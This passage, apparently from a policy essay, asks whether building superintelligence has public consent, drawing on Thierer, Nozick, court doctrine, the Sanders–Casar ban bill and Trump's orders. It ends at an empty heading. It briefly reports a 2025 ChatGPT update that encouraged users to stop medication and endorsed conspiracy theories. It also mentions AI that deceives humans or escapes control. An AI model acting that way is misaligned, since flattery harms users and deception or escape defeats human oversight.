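In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue that a government needs the continuing consent of the governed, who must be able to revoke it, and that any AI described as "democratic" should meet the same standard. They propose letting the public report problems with an AI system to an organization that looks for patterns and acts on them. The United States already collects reports of vaccine side effects in this way. Dai and colleagues know of no similar public system in mainstream use for AI.

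Dai and colleagues describe one case in which users got a company to reverse a decision without such a system. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and people complained online that it was encouraging users to stop taking their medication and endorsing conspiracy theories. OpenAI reversed the change about a week later. Dai and colleagues suspect that the complaints worked because the failures were so easy to share on social media. Problems that affect fewer people, or that are less interesting to share, may get no such response. The users were also objecting to a product they could see, whereas a company can train a far more capable model for months before the public sees anything.

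The ability to withdraw is especially important when consent is tacit. In Locke's *Second Treatise of Government*, a person who explicitly joins a society is normally bound to it for life, but one who has consented only tacitly is free again when she gives up what she was enjoying. A chatbot user can close her account at any time. By Locke's reasoning, this would end any agreement she had made by using the chatbot, but the company would continue its research and she would be exposed to the results like everyone else.

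Withdrawing consent as a country would take more than ending the government's endorsement. A president could do that immediately by rescinding the orders that promote AI, but companies could keep developing it with their own computers and staff. To stop them, Congress would have to pass a law, and officials would need to know which models were being trained, have the power to halt the training, and act before anyone released or lost control of a dangerous model. Foreign developers could continue unless their governments also agreed to stop them.

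A defender might point out that consent doesn't always have to be revocable, since patients validly consent to operations that no one can undo. But a surgeon explains the operation and gets the patient's agreement before starting, rather than inferring it from his silence.

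## The view that private AI development needs no public authorization

Some defenders of AI development think that companies don't need a mandate, an appropriation or anybody's tacit consent to do it. In their view, the companies are like a woman repainting her own kitchen, who needs nobody's consent, rather than a surgeon, who needs consent because he is about to cut the patient open.

People who hold this view are broadly right about the law, since no American law forbids private AI development. It is harder to say whether the companies have a moral right to proceed without asking the public.

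### The permission question

Adam Thierer, the R Street scholar who criticized Biden for making AI law by decree, has spent much of his career arguing that inventors shouldn't need permission. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) asks whether people must "seek the blessing of public officials" before they develop and release a new technology, and answers that by default they should be free to try it. In his view, anyone who wants to stop them has to make a compelling case that the invention will seriously harm society, and society can deal with any later problems as they arise. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which inventors have to prove in advance that they won't cause harm.

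Thierer's main example is the internet. The US government barred commercial use of it until around 1990. A 1982 handbook warned students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that sending email for profit over ARPANET, the government network that came before the internet, was "both anti-social and illegal". Thierer accepts that the officials meant well, but thinks they couldn't imagine what they were preventing. Once the government lifted the ban, people built online shops, search engines and social networks without asking anyone's permission. While the ban lasted, hardly anybody noticed the loss, because people don't miss services that have never existed.

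The same reasoning counts against asking voters first. A 1985 referendum on opening the network to business would have required voters to weigh dangers they could easily picture against benefits nobody could describe. Existing companies can also lobby against a new rival, while its future customers don't yet know they will want its product. Thierer quotes Congressman Jim Cooper's remark that "the future has no lobbyists" in the 2016 edition of the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*.

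Thierer says in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* that a strict precautionary rule would have banned planes, trains and automobiles, which were all dangerous at first and became safer through trial and error. New drugs do need permission from the Food and Drug Administration, and one venture capitalist he quotes said he would "scream in fear and run away" from any business plan that required it.

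Writers in this tradition now apply the argument to AI. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* credits permissionless innovation with producing AI companies that the public had never heard of a few years ago. It argues that if officials controlled AI, companies would compete to please politicians, and the government could influence the answers people get from models. After the November midterms, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, urged legislators not to block "beneficial uses of AI that we could not even imagine in 2026".

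On this view, it hardly matters whether Trump's AI policy was democratically authorized. Thierer wants policymakers to give entrepreneurs a "clear green light", but this would only assure companies that the government won't interfere with what they already had a right to do. A defender of the view can therefore concede that Trump had no mandate to pursue AI dominance and that Congress never ratified that goal.

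### What happens while nobody decides

Thierer accepts that the public may forbid a technology. In a passage from his 2020 book, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he writes that innovators should be free to experiment "unless we can agree that a compelling reason exists" to stop them. His rule mostly determines what happens until people reach such an agreement. If Congress is deadlocked over superintelligence, development continues under Thierer's default but stops under a precautionary one. Since Congress often fails to act for reasons that have little to do with the merits, the choice of default may matter more than what its members think about AI.

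Thierer would generally restrict a technology in advance only if it poses "immediate and extreme threats to human welfare". He also wants policymakers to have clear evidence of actual rather than hypothetical harm before they restrict it. This standard is sensible for ride-hailing and home rentals, two of his examples, because a city can quickly change rules that turn out to be wrong. Thierer quotes the writer Virginia Postrel, who calls mistakes "the correctable by-products of experimentation". But losing control of a superintelligence might not be correctable, and clear evidence of harm could come too late.

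A defender can answer that people have predicted disaster from many new technologies, and that if an imagined catastrophe justified a ban, nobody could build anything. This is a good reason to ask how credible a particular catastrophe is. According to R Street's essay, extreme proposals for controlling AI returned after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. A warning from a model's own developer is harder to dismiss as panic, although Thierer has pointed out that companies sometimes exaggerate dangers to sell their solutions. A defender could also cite Anthropic's delay as evidence that companies can be careful without a law.

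### Risk to people who have not agreed

A woman can paint her kitchen without consulting her neighbors because the paint can't hurt them, but she can't ignore them if she digs under the building they share, even if she owns the floor she is drilling through. Many people would likewise say that a company developing superintelligence isn't free to put others in serious danger without their agreement.

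People who dislike government can make this objection too. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) defended strong individual rights and a state that did little more than protect them, but he still found risk a serious problem for his theory. He treated each person's rights as a boundary and asked why we shouldn't let people cross it if they fully compensate the victim afterwards.

One of Nozick's answers was that people would be afraid. You might think an acquaintance lucky if you heard that he broke his arm and won $2,000 in compensation, but if a man told you that he might break your arm next month and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would probably spend the month afraid. If the law allowed this, people whose arms were never broken would be afraid too, and nobody would compensate them for it. Nozick added that some injuries may be impossible to compensate, in which case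 a rule requiring payment afterwards would effectively forbid them.

Nozick didn't want to forbid everything that might hurt someone, because many ordinary activities carry some risk. Under one possible test, an act violates a person's rights if the probability of a harm multiplied by its size reaches a fixed threshold. But natural-rights theorists think that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so they can't easily say that small expected harms don't count. Nozick couldn't find a principled place for the natural-rights tradition to set the threshold.

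The size of the risk matters in practice, though. An industry that gave each of 340 million Americans a one in ten million chance of dying each year would kill about 34 of them a year on average, and society tolerates plenty of industries that kill more. If building superintelligence carried a one in a hundred chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be 3.4 million Americans and a hundredth of everyone else in the world. These figures are illustrations, and people disagree enormously about the real risk.

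Nozick also pointed out that a mine or railroad can expose a passerby to as much danger as a forced game of Russian roulette, if the gun has enough chambers. We might allow the railroad and forbid the game because the railroad is valuable enough to justify the risk. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that someone with a rule-based morality could hardly oppose AGI without hypocrisy, since it only raises the possibility that people may die. But a person can accept railroads and reject Russian roulette without hypocrisy, even though both only raise that possibility.

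But somebody has to judge which activities are valuable enough, and Nozick noted that people living without a government would have no central body "capable of making, or entitled to make, these decisions". An AI company that says the benefits of superintelligence outweigh the danger is making the railroad's argument, and it can't reasonably judge its own case.

An AI company might offer compensation instead. Nozick considered letting people take risks if they compensate either whoever gets hurt or everyone they endanger. Paying the victims works well enough for a minor injury caused by a delivery robot, but not when the damage exceeds the company's assets or the victims are dead. Nozick suggested that people could sell the right to compensation for their own death in advance to a firm that bought many such rights, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the firm's owners.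 Paying everyone at risk would be fairer, but Nozick thought that calculating and making the payments would be enormously expensive, even without imagining billions of recipients.

He also discussed the legal scholar Charles Fried's idea that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death. Driving fits this bargain because drivers endanger one another. Very few people train frontier models, so almost everyone would bear the risk of superintelligence without imposing it on others. A defender can reply that almost everyone would also benefit from new medicines and cheaper goods. That could make the bargain fair if the risk were normal, but critics deny that it is.

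### How far a libertarian can resist this

The economist Murray Rothbard, an anarchist, thought Nozick had conceded far too much. He warned that once people may use force to stop whatever they find risky, "the sky is the limit", and any tyranny can be justified by pointing to somebody's fear. In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, the philosopher Jared Warren (2026) defends a version of this reply. He distinguishes starting to violate someone's rights, as an armed robber does when he tries to enter your home, from merely making a violation more likely, as a group of known robbers does by meeting for pizza. In his view, only the robber at the door has done something that justifies self-defense. A defender of private AI development could say that a company training a model has, at most, made a violation more likely.

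This distinction protects people from governments that use vague fears as an excuse, as governments often have. But Warren admits in a footnote that it would not obviously cover drunk driving or "dangerous science experiments", and training a system that might escape human control looks a lot like a dangerous science experiment. He also imagines a Professor Evil who builds a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. Natural-rights theorists disagree about whether to make an exception for such cases, but Warren thinks it would be fine to kill a mad scientist to save the world. A libertarian who agrees with him can't treat a company's project as purely its own business if the project is likely enough to end in catastrophe. Whether superintelligence is that dangerous is a factual dispute that a theory of rights can't settle.

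Cato regards data centers as important infrastructure but thinks local communities should be free to refuse them. If neighbors can refuse a data center, it is hard to see why people who might die from the AI trained there should have no say. Cato could answer that a data center's effects on a town are visible, while the danger from superintelligence is speculative.

The objection applies only to AI projects that expose outsiders to serious danger, so companies wouldn't need public permission to build something like a spam filter. Since no company could ask billions of people one by one, some public decision would have to replace their individual consent. Congress could at most make that decision on behalf of Americans.

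### When the government helps

A company has a weaker claim to be left alone if it has asked the government for help. AI companies can draw on public money, federal land and defense contracts, and the administration has tried to block state laws that would restrain them. A critic can argue that a project with so much official support is partly the government's own, and that the government therefore owes the public a justification for it.

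One reply is that most industries get government help without a vote on whether they should exist. American farmers get subsidized crop insurance, airlines rely on federal air traffic controllers, and drug companies build on taxpayer-funded research. If government help meant that an industry needed public authorization, nearly every industry would need it.

This reply works for ordinary subsidies. Taxpayers get a say over a farmer's subsidy, and they don't thereby get a say over his wheat.

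Subsidizing one company leaves everyone else's legal protections as they were, but blocking a state's safety law removes a protection that its elected legislature chose. In the basement example, the dig is still the owner's if the committee only lends her some electricity, but the committee shares the blame for a collapse if it also makes the other residents remove the steel braces from their own walls. Cato objects that a California or New York law can in practice regulate the whole country, binding people who never voted for it. That is a good argument for a single national rule, but Congress would be the natural body to make one.

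Even the internet depended on public decisions. It grew out of a government network, and the government chose to open it to business. In his 2016 edition, Thierer gives much of the credit for what followed to acts of Congress, including a 1998 ban on discriminatory internet taxes and Section 230 of a 1996 law, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. He thinks today's internet probably wouldn't exist without Section 230. Although nobody voted on whether to build search engines or social networks, Congress voted to take away some people's right to sue over harm they suffered online.

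Some advocates of permissionless innovation agree that government involvement can change the character of a business. R Street reports that the Trump administration has acquired stakes in a dozen companies, including Intel, and used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open. Officials have also reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about sharing in their ownership or profits. R Street warns that if that happened, choices about model design would become "political decisions". It concludes that the government should stay out, but a critic can accept this premise and conclude that the public should have a vote as long as the government is involved.

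The most consistent version of this view would have the government stop both promoting and restraining AI. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* comes close. It opposes stifling AI but also criticizes the White House for proposing grants and tax incentives, arguing that AI will succeed "without the encouragement of Washington, D.C." If that is true, the subsidies are hard to justify. If they do make a difference, perhaps by helping American companies develop AI sooner, the government is partly responsible for the pace and any danger that comes from hurrying.

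Whether a company needs public authorization to build superintelligence depends more on the size of the risk than on how much government support the company receives. If superintelligence were no more dangerous than a new search engine, even generous support would need only the usual budget votes. But a company that had never taken public money would still have no right to build superintelligence on its own authority if doing so had a one in ten chance of killing everyone. Under Thierer's rule, critics must show that the danger is serious, but the companies that build the most advanced models hold much of the evidence about them.

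## The view that only an explicit decision would count

Some critics of the AI race would put the burden of proof on developers, whereas Thierer's rule puts it on whoever wants to stop a technology. In their view, building superintelligence would be so large a step, and so hard to reverse, that only an open decision by the public or its representatives could authorize it. A president's policy, a research budget and the public's silence would not be enough, however much they seemed to favor AI.

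### Why bigger decisions need more specific consent

Directors of an American company can sign leases and launch products without asking the shareholders, but they generally need a shareholder vote to merge the company or sell nearly everything it owns. Similarly, Congress can change a tax rate by ordinary law, but a constitutional amendment normally needs two-thirds of each chamber and then three-quarters of the states.

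General permission covers only what people could reasonably have had in mind when they gave it. Shareholders elect directors to run the business, so a director who wanted to sell it could hardly claim that the shareholders had already agreed. Ordinary mistakes are also easier to correct than a merger. Shareholders can replace the directors who signed a bad lease, and the lease will eventually run out. A merger is very hard to undo, so shareholders have to vote before it happens.

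Most AI policy is like a lease, which a company's managers can sign without a shareholder vote, but superintelligence looks more like a merger, which usually needs one. Voters who liked the idea of American AI leadership may have been thinking of jobs, chip factories or competition with China, and a later election might not undo a disaster.

Legislators can decide in advance whether companies should build superintelligence, but they could not have made a similar decision about the industrial revolution. This difference matters because a defender of the AI race can reply that transformative AI is by definition comparable to the industrial revolution, which nobody authorized either. The industrial revolution came from separate decisions by thousands of mill owners and engineers, and no member of Parliament in 1770 could have predicted their combined effect. Today a few companies have announced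 superintelligence as a goal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because training frontier models takes huge, visible and expensive computing facilities.

This answer is weaker if AI becomes transformative gradually, through many ordinary products that each seem harmless. There would then be no single step to authorize, and critics would have to ask for a series of smaller decisions.

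A legislature can make an explicit decision without a referendum, and even against public opinion. In 1955 about 83 percent of Swedish voters rejected a switch to driving on the right. Parliament voted for the switch anyway in 1963, and the country changed sides in 1967. The decision was still explicit, because representatives had openly decided the question and voters knew who was responsible.

### How the Supreme Court treats large claims of power

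American courts apply a similar idea to the executive. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency or president claiming a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress rather than rely on a vague phrase in an old statute.

The Supreme Court first relied on the major questions doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had adopted a plan that would have shifted electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. It did so under a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act that let it base pollution limits on the "best system of emission reduction". The Court held, six to three, that these words did not clearly give the agency so much power. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a decision "of such magnitude and consequence" belonged to Congress, or to an agency acting on a clear delegation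 from it.

Elena Kagan, by then a justice, argued in dissent that Congress writes broad laws on purpose, because it can't foresee every problem an agency will face, and that the majority was putting judges in charge of climate policy. Her objection is serious for anyone who demands specific consent, since legislators who had to name every power in advance would get much less done.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett defended the major questions doctrine with an everyday example in a 2023 case about student loans. Parents going away for the weekend give the babysitter a credit card and tell her to make sure the kids have fun. If she takes the kids on an overnight trip to an amusement park, she has arguably followed the instruction, but most parents would say they never agreed to that. In Barrett's view, the doctrine only reflects how people ordinarily understand a general instruction.

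In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Court considered a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" imports during an emergency. Trump had used the law to impose tariffs on most of the world. The Court held, six to three, that it does not authorize tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan and two others thought that ordinary methods of reading a statute gave the same answer. The ruling on tariffs is therefore firm, but it gives the doctrine weaker support, especially in emergencies and foreign affairs, where the dissenters thought the doctrine shouldn't apply.

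The doctrine applies to superintelligence only by analogy. Like the ratification cases, it concerns the powers of officials, and a company doesn't need those powers to train a model.

The doctrine could even help the companies. If a president used the 1977 emergency law to halt all large training runs, the companies would sue and cite the tariff case to argue that Congress had never clearly given the president that power. The doctrine would help critics of the race mainly if the government relied on an old research statute to authorize its own superintelligence project. Critics can still use the doctrine's reasoning, but they have to defend it as a principle of democracy, since no court will enforce the doctrine against a developer.

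### Deciding whether to build AI and deciding how it behaves

Belfield comes close to this principle when he compares three ways to build AI up to and including AGI: private companies, a single government, or a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. He wants the project to be legitimate, by which he means that people widely accept the process as fair and that the project spreads the benefits broadly. He adds that the changes to society "may be so profound as to require democratic consent". He ranks the private projects last on legitimacy.

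He doesn't say what form the consent should take. He thinks a project run by several democratically accountable governments would face fewer legitimacy concerns, and he doesn't ask for a separate vote. His paper supports the claim that companies lack the authority to make this decision alone more strongly than the claim that only an explicit vote could supply that authority.

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri discusses the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe the values it wants its Claude models to have. He praises the company's seriousness and openness but argues that transparency "is not the same as democratic authorization", because publishing a document doesn't make those who wrote it accountable to the people it affects.

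Abiri also points out that Anthropic tried something more democratic in 2023, when it invited about a thousand Americans to propose principles for a model. Their list overlapped roughly half with the company's, and a model trained on it showed less bias on nine measures while performing equally well. In his view, the 2026 document took no account of this experiment.

Good results don't give a developer authority either. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the example of social media, which let far more people speak to a wide audience but left many of them asking why a few companies should set the rules. So a developer can't cite its published plans or a working product as proof that the public authorized its AI.

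But Abiri is writing about who decides how AI behaves, which is a separate question from whether anyone should build it. Citizens could write a superintelligence's entire constitution before anyone had asked them whether they wanted it built. Congress could also vote to build a superintelligence and leave its values to the engineers.

The distinction matters because some arguments work better for one question than for the other. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask why the public, rather than experts, should choose an AI's values. Reasonable people disagree about values, so nobody can simply prove that the experts have chosen correctly, and a democratic process might supply the missing justification. They think the most promising argument is that without such a process, the experts' choices would coerce people illegitimately,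 but they caution that it works only if an AI's values can coerce its users.

It is doubtful that someone who dislikes one chatbot and can switch to another is being coerced. Coercion is much less doubtful in the case of a decision to build superintelligence, since nobody could avoid the consequences by choosing a different product. The argument from coercion may therefore be stronger for that decision, which Steingrüber and Baum don't discuss.

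### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

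A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), proposing a moratorium on new AI data centers, quotes the 2025 statement alongside an earlier open letter whose signatories asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They also objected to who was deciding, saying that such decisions must not go to "unelected tech leaders". But their pause would have been temporary, whereas the 2025 statement would let the public keep a prohibition in place indefinitely.

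Because the statement requires public support as well as scientific agreement on safety, the public could refuse superintelligence even if every scientist thought it safe. People might not want to live alongside machines smarter than they are, or might distrust the machines' owners. The signatories therefore treat public support as more than a check for danger.

The signatories don't say what counts as buy-in. A poll showing 70 percent support would arguably meet the condition, even though nobody would have decided anything. Buy-in is closer to sociological legitimacy, the belief that the developers are entitled to proceed, than to authorization. A signatory could answer that if the prohibition were a law, legislators would have to repeal it, so a formal decision would be needed as well as public support. That is a good answer, but it depends on legislators passing the law first.

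### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538.

Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill has two definitions of superintelligence. One covers a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks. The other covers a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The Hong Kong news site HK01 reports in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* that the prohibition extends to owning or funding such a system.

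The bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

A separate pause would apply to "advanced" AI, which generally means any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. A new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. According to The Standard, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, they would need a charter from the department and its approval before each deployment.

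That threshold is low. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about twice as much computing, and governments have tended to use a threshold ten times higher for extra scrutiny. The pause would therefore cover models far short of superintelligence, including some less powerful than those people have used for years.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees without decision-making power could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines this as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

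Both versions of the bill went to committee, and neither appears to have advanced since. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, wants the ban and the pause at the top of the Democrats' agenda on the first day.

Passing the bill would clearly be an explicit decision by Congress. The "permanent" ban would stay in force unless a later Congress repealed it, so anyone who wanted to build superintelligence in the United States would have to persuade legislators to vote openly to allow it.

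A vote against the bill would mean much less, because members couldn't vote on superintelligence separately. They might object only to the pause, the new department or the prison terms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, for instance, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". A one-page bill only about superintelligence would be a better test.

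### Whether legislators can define superintelligence

One objection to requiring a vote is that nobody can say precisely what the vote would be about. The bill's wording supports this objection somewhat. If a system has to outperform people, the test depends on whether "people" means average adults or the best specialists in each field, and on which tasks count as cognitive. A model could beat nearly everyone at mathematics and programming and still be worse than a competent office manager at running an office.

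The sponsors narrowed their definition of the systems to be banned in September. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which accompanied the announcement on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, which would have included most versions of AGI. By the time they introduced the bill, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Members who thought they were supporting a ban on AGI in early September would have been supporting something narrower three weeks later, although the bill would still have covered AGI systems that met its test for dangerous capabilities.

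The definition based on danger has a different problem. Belfield notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when it is too late to ban building it. Governments therefore use computing thresholds as a rough substitute. But a threshold works only while more capable models need more computing, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms could undermine it.

Legislators can partly get around this by voting on steps they can observe instead of on superintelligence as such. They could require a separate vote before anyone starts a training run above a certain size or lets AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar has said the bill targets the second of these steps, called recursive self-improvement.

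The objection is a bigger problem for those who think the public has already approved. If superintelligence is too vague for Congress to vote on, it is also too vague for voters to have endorsed by electing a president who promised AI leadership, since an election is a less specific signal of consent than a congressional vote.

### Whether one country can decide

An American vote wouldn't bind China. One of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions is that China could continue while the United States slowed down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

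Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and the bill would direct the government to seek agreements against superintelligence. The sponsors also mention export controls. The Reagan comparison also shows, though Sanders didn't spell this out, that rivalry with a hostile power doesn't have to prevent an explicit vote. In 1988 the Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve the treaty, which eliminated the two countries' medium-range missiles, and the vote helped commit the country to the deal.

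A treaty with China may be much harder to reach or verify. But even if no treaty is possible, that is a reason for members of Congress to vote against a ban rather than avoid voting. Someone who thinks the United States must build superintelligence before China does can make that case to Congress and ask for its approval.

The other half of the objection is that Americans can't speak for everyone else. They make up about 4 percent of the world's population, and a superintelligence that escaped human control would endanger the rest too. Belfield raises this problem for any national project, since one country would be making decisions that could affect all of humanity. He thinks a partnership of democracies would do better, although most of the world's people live outside the countries he has in mind.

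If Congress authorized superintelligence, it would be accepting the danger on behalf of people in other countries, who can't vote for its members. A ban might deprive them of some benefits, but it wouldn't expose them to a new danger. Congress can properly decide what companies in the United States may do, but its permission would establish only that Americans had agreed, which no one can establish now.

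### What happens if nobody votes

The most difficult objection is that demanding a vote before anyone can build superintelligence makes not building it the default, and nobody voted for that either. 41 senators could use the filibuster to keep superintelligence illegal even when most of the country wanted it, and people would meanwhile keep dying of diseases it might have cured.

A delay is irreversible for anyone who dies during it, so the common reply that society can end a delay but can't undo a catastrophe is true only for society as a whole. The two losses have to be weighed against each other. As a rough calculation, suppose superintelligence would prevent a tenth of the about 60 million deaths each year, so that each year of delay meant 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay would save more lives than were lost to it if it lowered the chance of everyone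 dying by more than 0.075 percentage points.

Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks another year of safety research would remove a hundredth of it should accept the delay, but someone who puts the whole risk at one in ten thousand should not. Counting future generations would favor caution much more strongly, while larger medical benefits would favor speed. The numbers are only illustrations, but they suggest that the demand for a vote can't rest on democratic principle alone and also needs a credible case that the danger is serious.

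The Sanders and Casar bill is open to this objection because its pause would end only once the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. A president could prolong the pause for years by never filling the posts. Congress would have decided to stop advanced AI temporarily, but the government's inaction could make the stop indefinite.

Congress could prevent this by guaranteeing itself a vote. Since 1974 it has at times promised to vote on trade agreements within a fixed period, without amendments or a filibuster. A law on superintelligence could promise the same for any proposal to lift a ban, which would then need only a majority in each chamber and the president's signature. Legislators would still have to decide what companies may do until the vote, but a pause of known length is much easier to justify than one that lasts until officials choose to act.

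## Whether backing for "AI leadership" covers AGI and superintelligence

Trump has openly approved of American leadership in AI, so nobody needs to infer his approval from a budget or from silence. But anyone who cites that approval as support for AGI or superintelligence has to show that "leadership" includes them.

### What the orders and the Action Plan ask for

The January 2025 order mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In the Federal Register text, Trump gives "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" as his reasons for wanting AI dominance. He takes his definition of AI from a federal statute, *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, where it means a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" to serve objectives set by humans.

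A spam filter fits this definition, and AGI probably would too. A definition this wide only shows which systems the order could apply to, although a defender could use it to argue that an order promoting "AI" literally promotes AGI. If a mayor promises to make her city a leader in vehicles, and the city's legal definition of a vehicle includes tanks, it wouldn't follow that she wants tanks. The definition may also exclude the system that critics fear most, since a superintelligence pursuing its own objectives would arguably not be serving human-defined ones. The drafters were using a standard definition and almost certainly weren't thinking about this.

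The body of the AI Action Plan, as AGORA reproduces it, doesn't use the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence". It comes closest when it recommends funding research into "new and transformative paradigms" that would make AI more capable. In the plan's introduction, however, the White House predicted that AI would bring about an industrial revolution. Transformative AI is AI with effects on that scale, so the White House did welcome something very like it. But its examples were new materials, chemicals, drugs and energy sources, which a country might get from specialized scientific models without building AI that outperforms people at most cognitive work.

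Most of the plan is about using AI and supplying the infrastructure and workers it requires. The White House wrote that the bottleneck was slow adoption, especially in large organizations such as hospitals, and "not necessarily the availability of models." It recommended faster permits for data centers, more electricity, AI exports to allies and training for electricians. It also warned that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and proposed research on controlling them.

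*Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) opens by describing a "race for global technology dominance" in AI, but the program's goal is to speed up scientific discovery. Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project but doesn't appear to have mentioned AGI.

In the June 2026 order, Trump combined innovation with security and again mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence. The order refers to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies using classified tests of how well a model can attack or defend computers. A model that is very good at hacking could therefore qualify even if it is mediocre at everything else.

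The June order favors developers in one passage, where Trump wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing them. That is good evidence that he didn't want to restrict these models, but not requiring a license doesn't amount to granting one. Both the January and June orders also end with a standard clause denying that they create "any right or benefit" that anyone could enforce against the government, so a company couldn't use either order as a permit.

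### A proposal that did name AGI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on relations with China, and party leaders in Congress choose its 12 members. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. They suggested giving AI, cloud and data center companies long-term contracts and giving the project top priority for supplies.

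If Congress had enacted this proposal, its endorsement of AGI would be hard to deny, because the law would have named the technology, made getting it first a national goal and funded the work. But the commission can only advise, and Congress didn't adopt the proposal. The following year, in section 1535 of the defense act, Congress asked the Pentagon to plan for AGI, not to acquire it. Trump could also have used the commission's proposal as a model when he compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project, but he applied the comparison to science.

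This contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that officials knew how to ask for AGI and chose not to. They may have wanted AGI but left the term out of the orders because it is vague or sounded too much like science fiction for an official document.

### When "super intelligence" became the official name for AI

On 29 September 2026, Trump told agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so we can learn very little from the term's appearance in official documents since then. In the order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, he wrote that current systems increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". The Navy promptly applied the new name to everything it had called AI, including in wargame documents, according to *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* (2026).

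Trump has since endorsed "super intelligence" by name, but under his own order the phrase means AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes him as saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins". In November he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). In the same post he also said that states could get rich "by having them", which makes more sense if he was thinking of data centers than of a machine smarter than everyone.

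It would be risky to read a considered view of machine superintelligence into Trump's choice of word, since he explained it at the White House by saying that "super is the best word of all" and the simplest. A defender can reasonably point out that some companies use the word for AI far beyond human ability, and that Trump had just had lunch with the people trying to build it. He may well want them to succeed.

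The confusion could spread to statutes. Trump's order gives his science adviser until late November to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and changes to laws that use the term "artificial intelligence". The definition is supposed to reflect a "continuously advancing technological frontier", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump mandates 'super intelligence' replace 'AI' in US government*. Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be public.

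If Congress simply replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, the Act's first purpose would become continued American leadership in super intelligence. A future reader could quote this as proof that Congress had voted to race for superintelligence, even though members had only changed a name. The wording would be much stronger evidence if Congress defined the term as AI that greatly exceeds human ability, as Sanders and Casar roughly do in their ban, and stated that the country should build it.

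### What the companies promised in the accord

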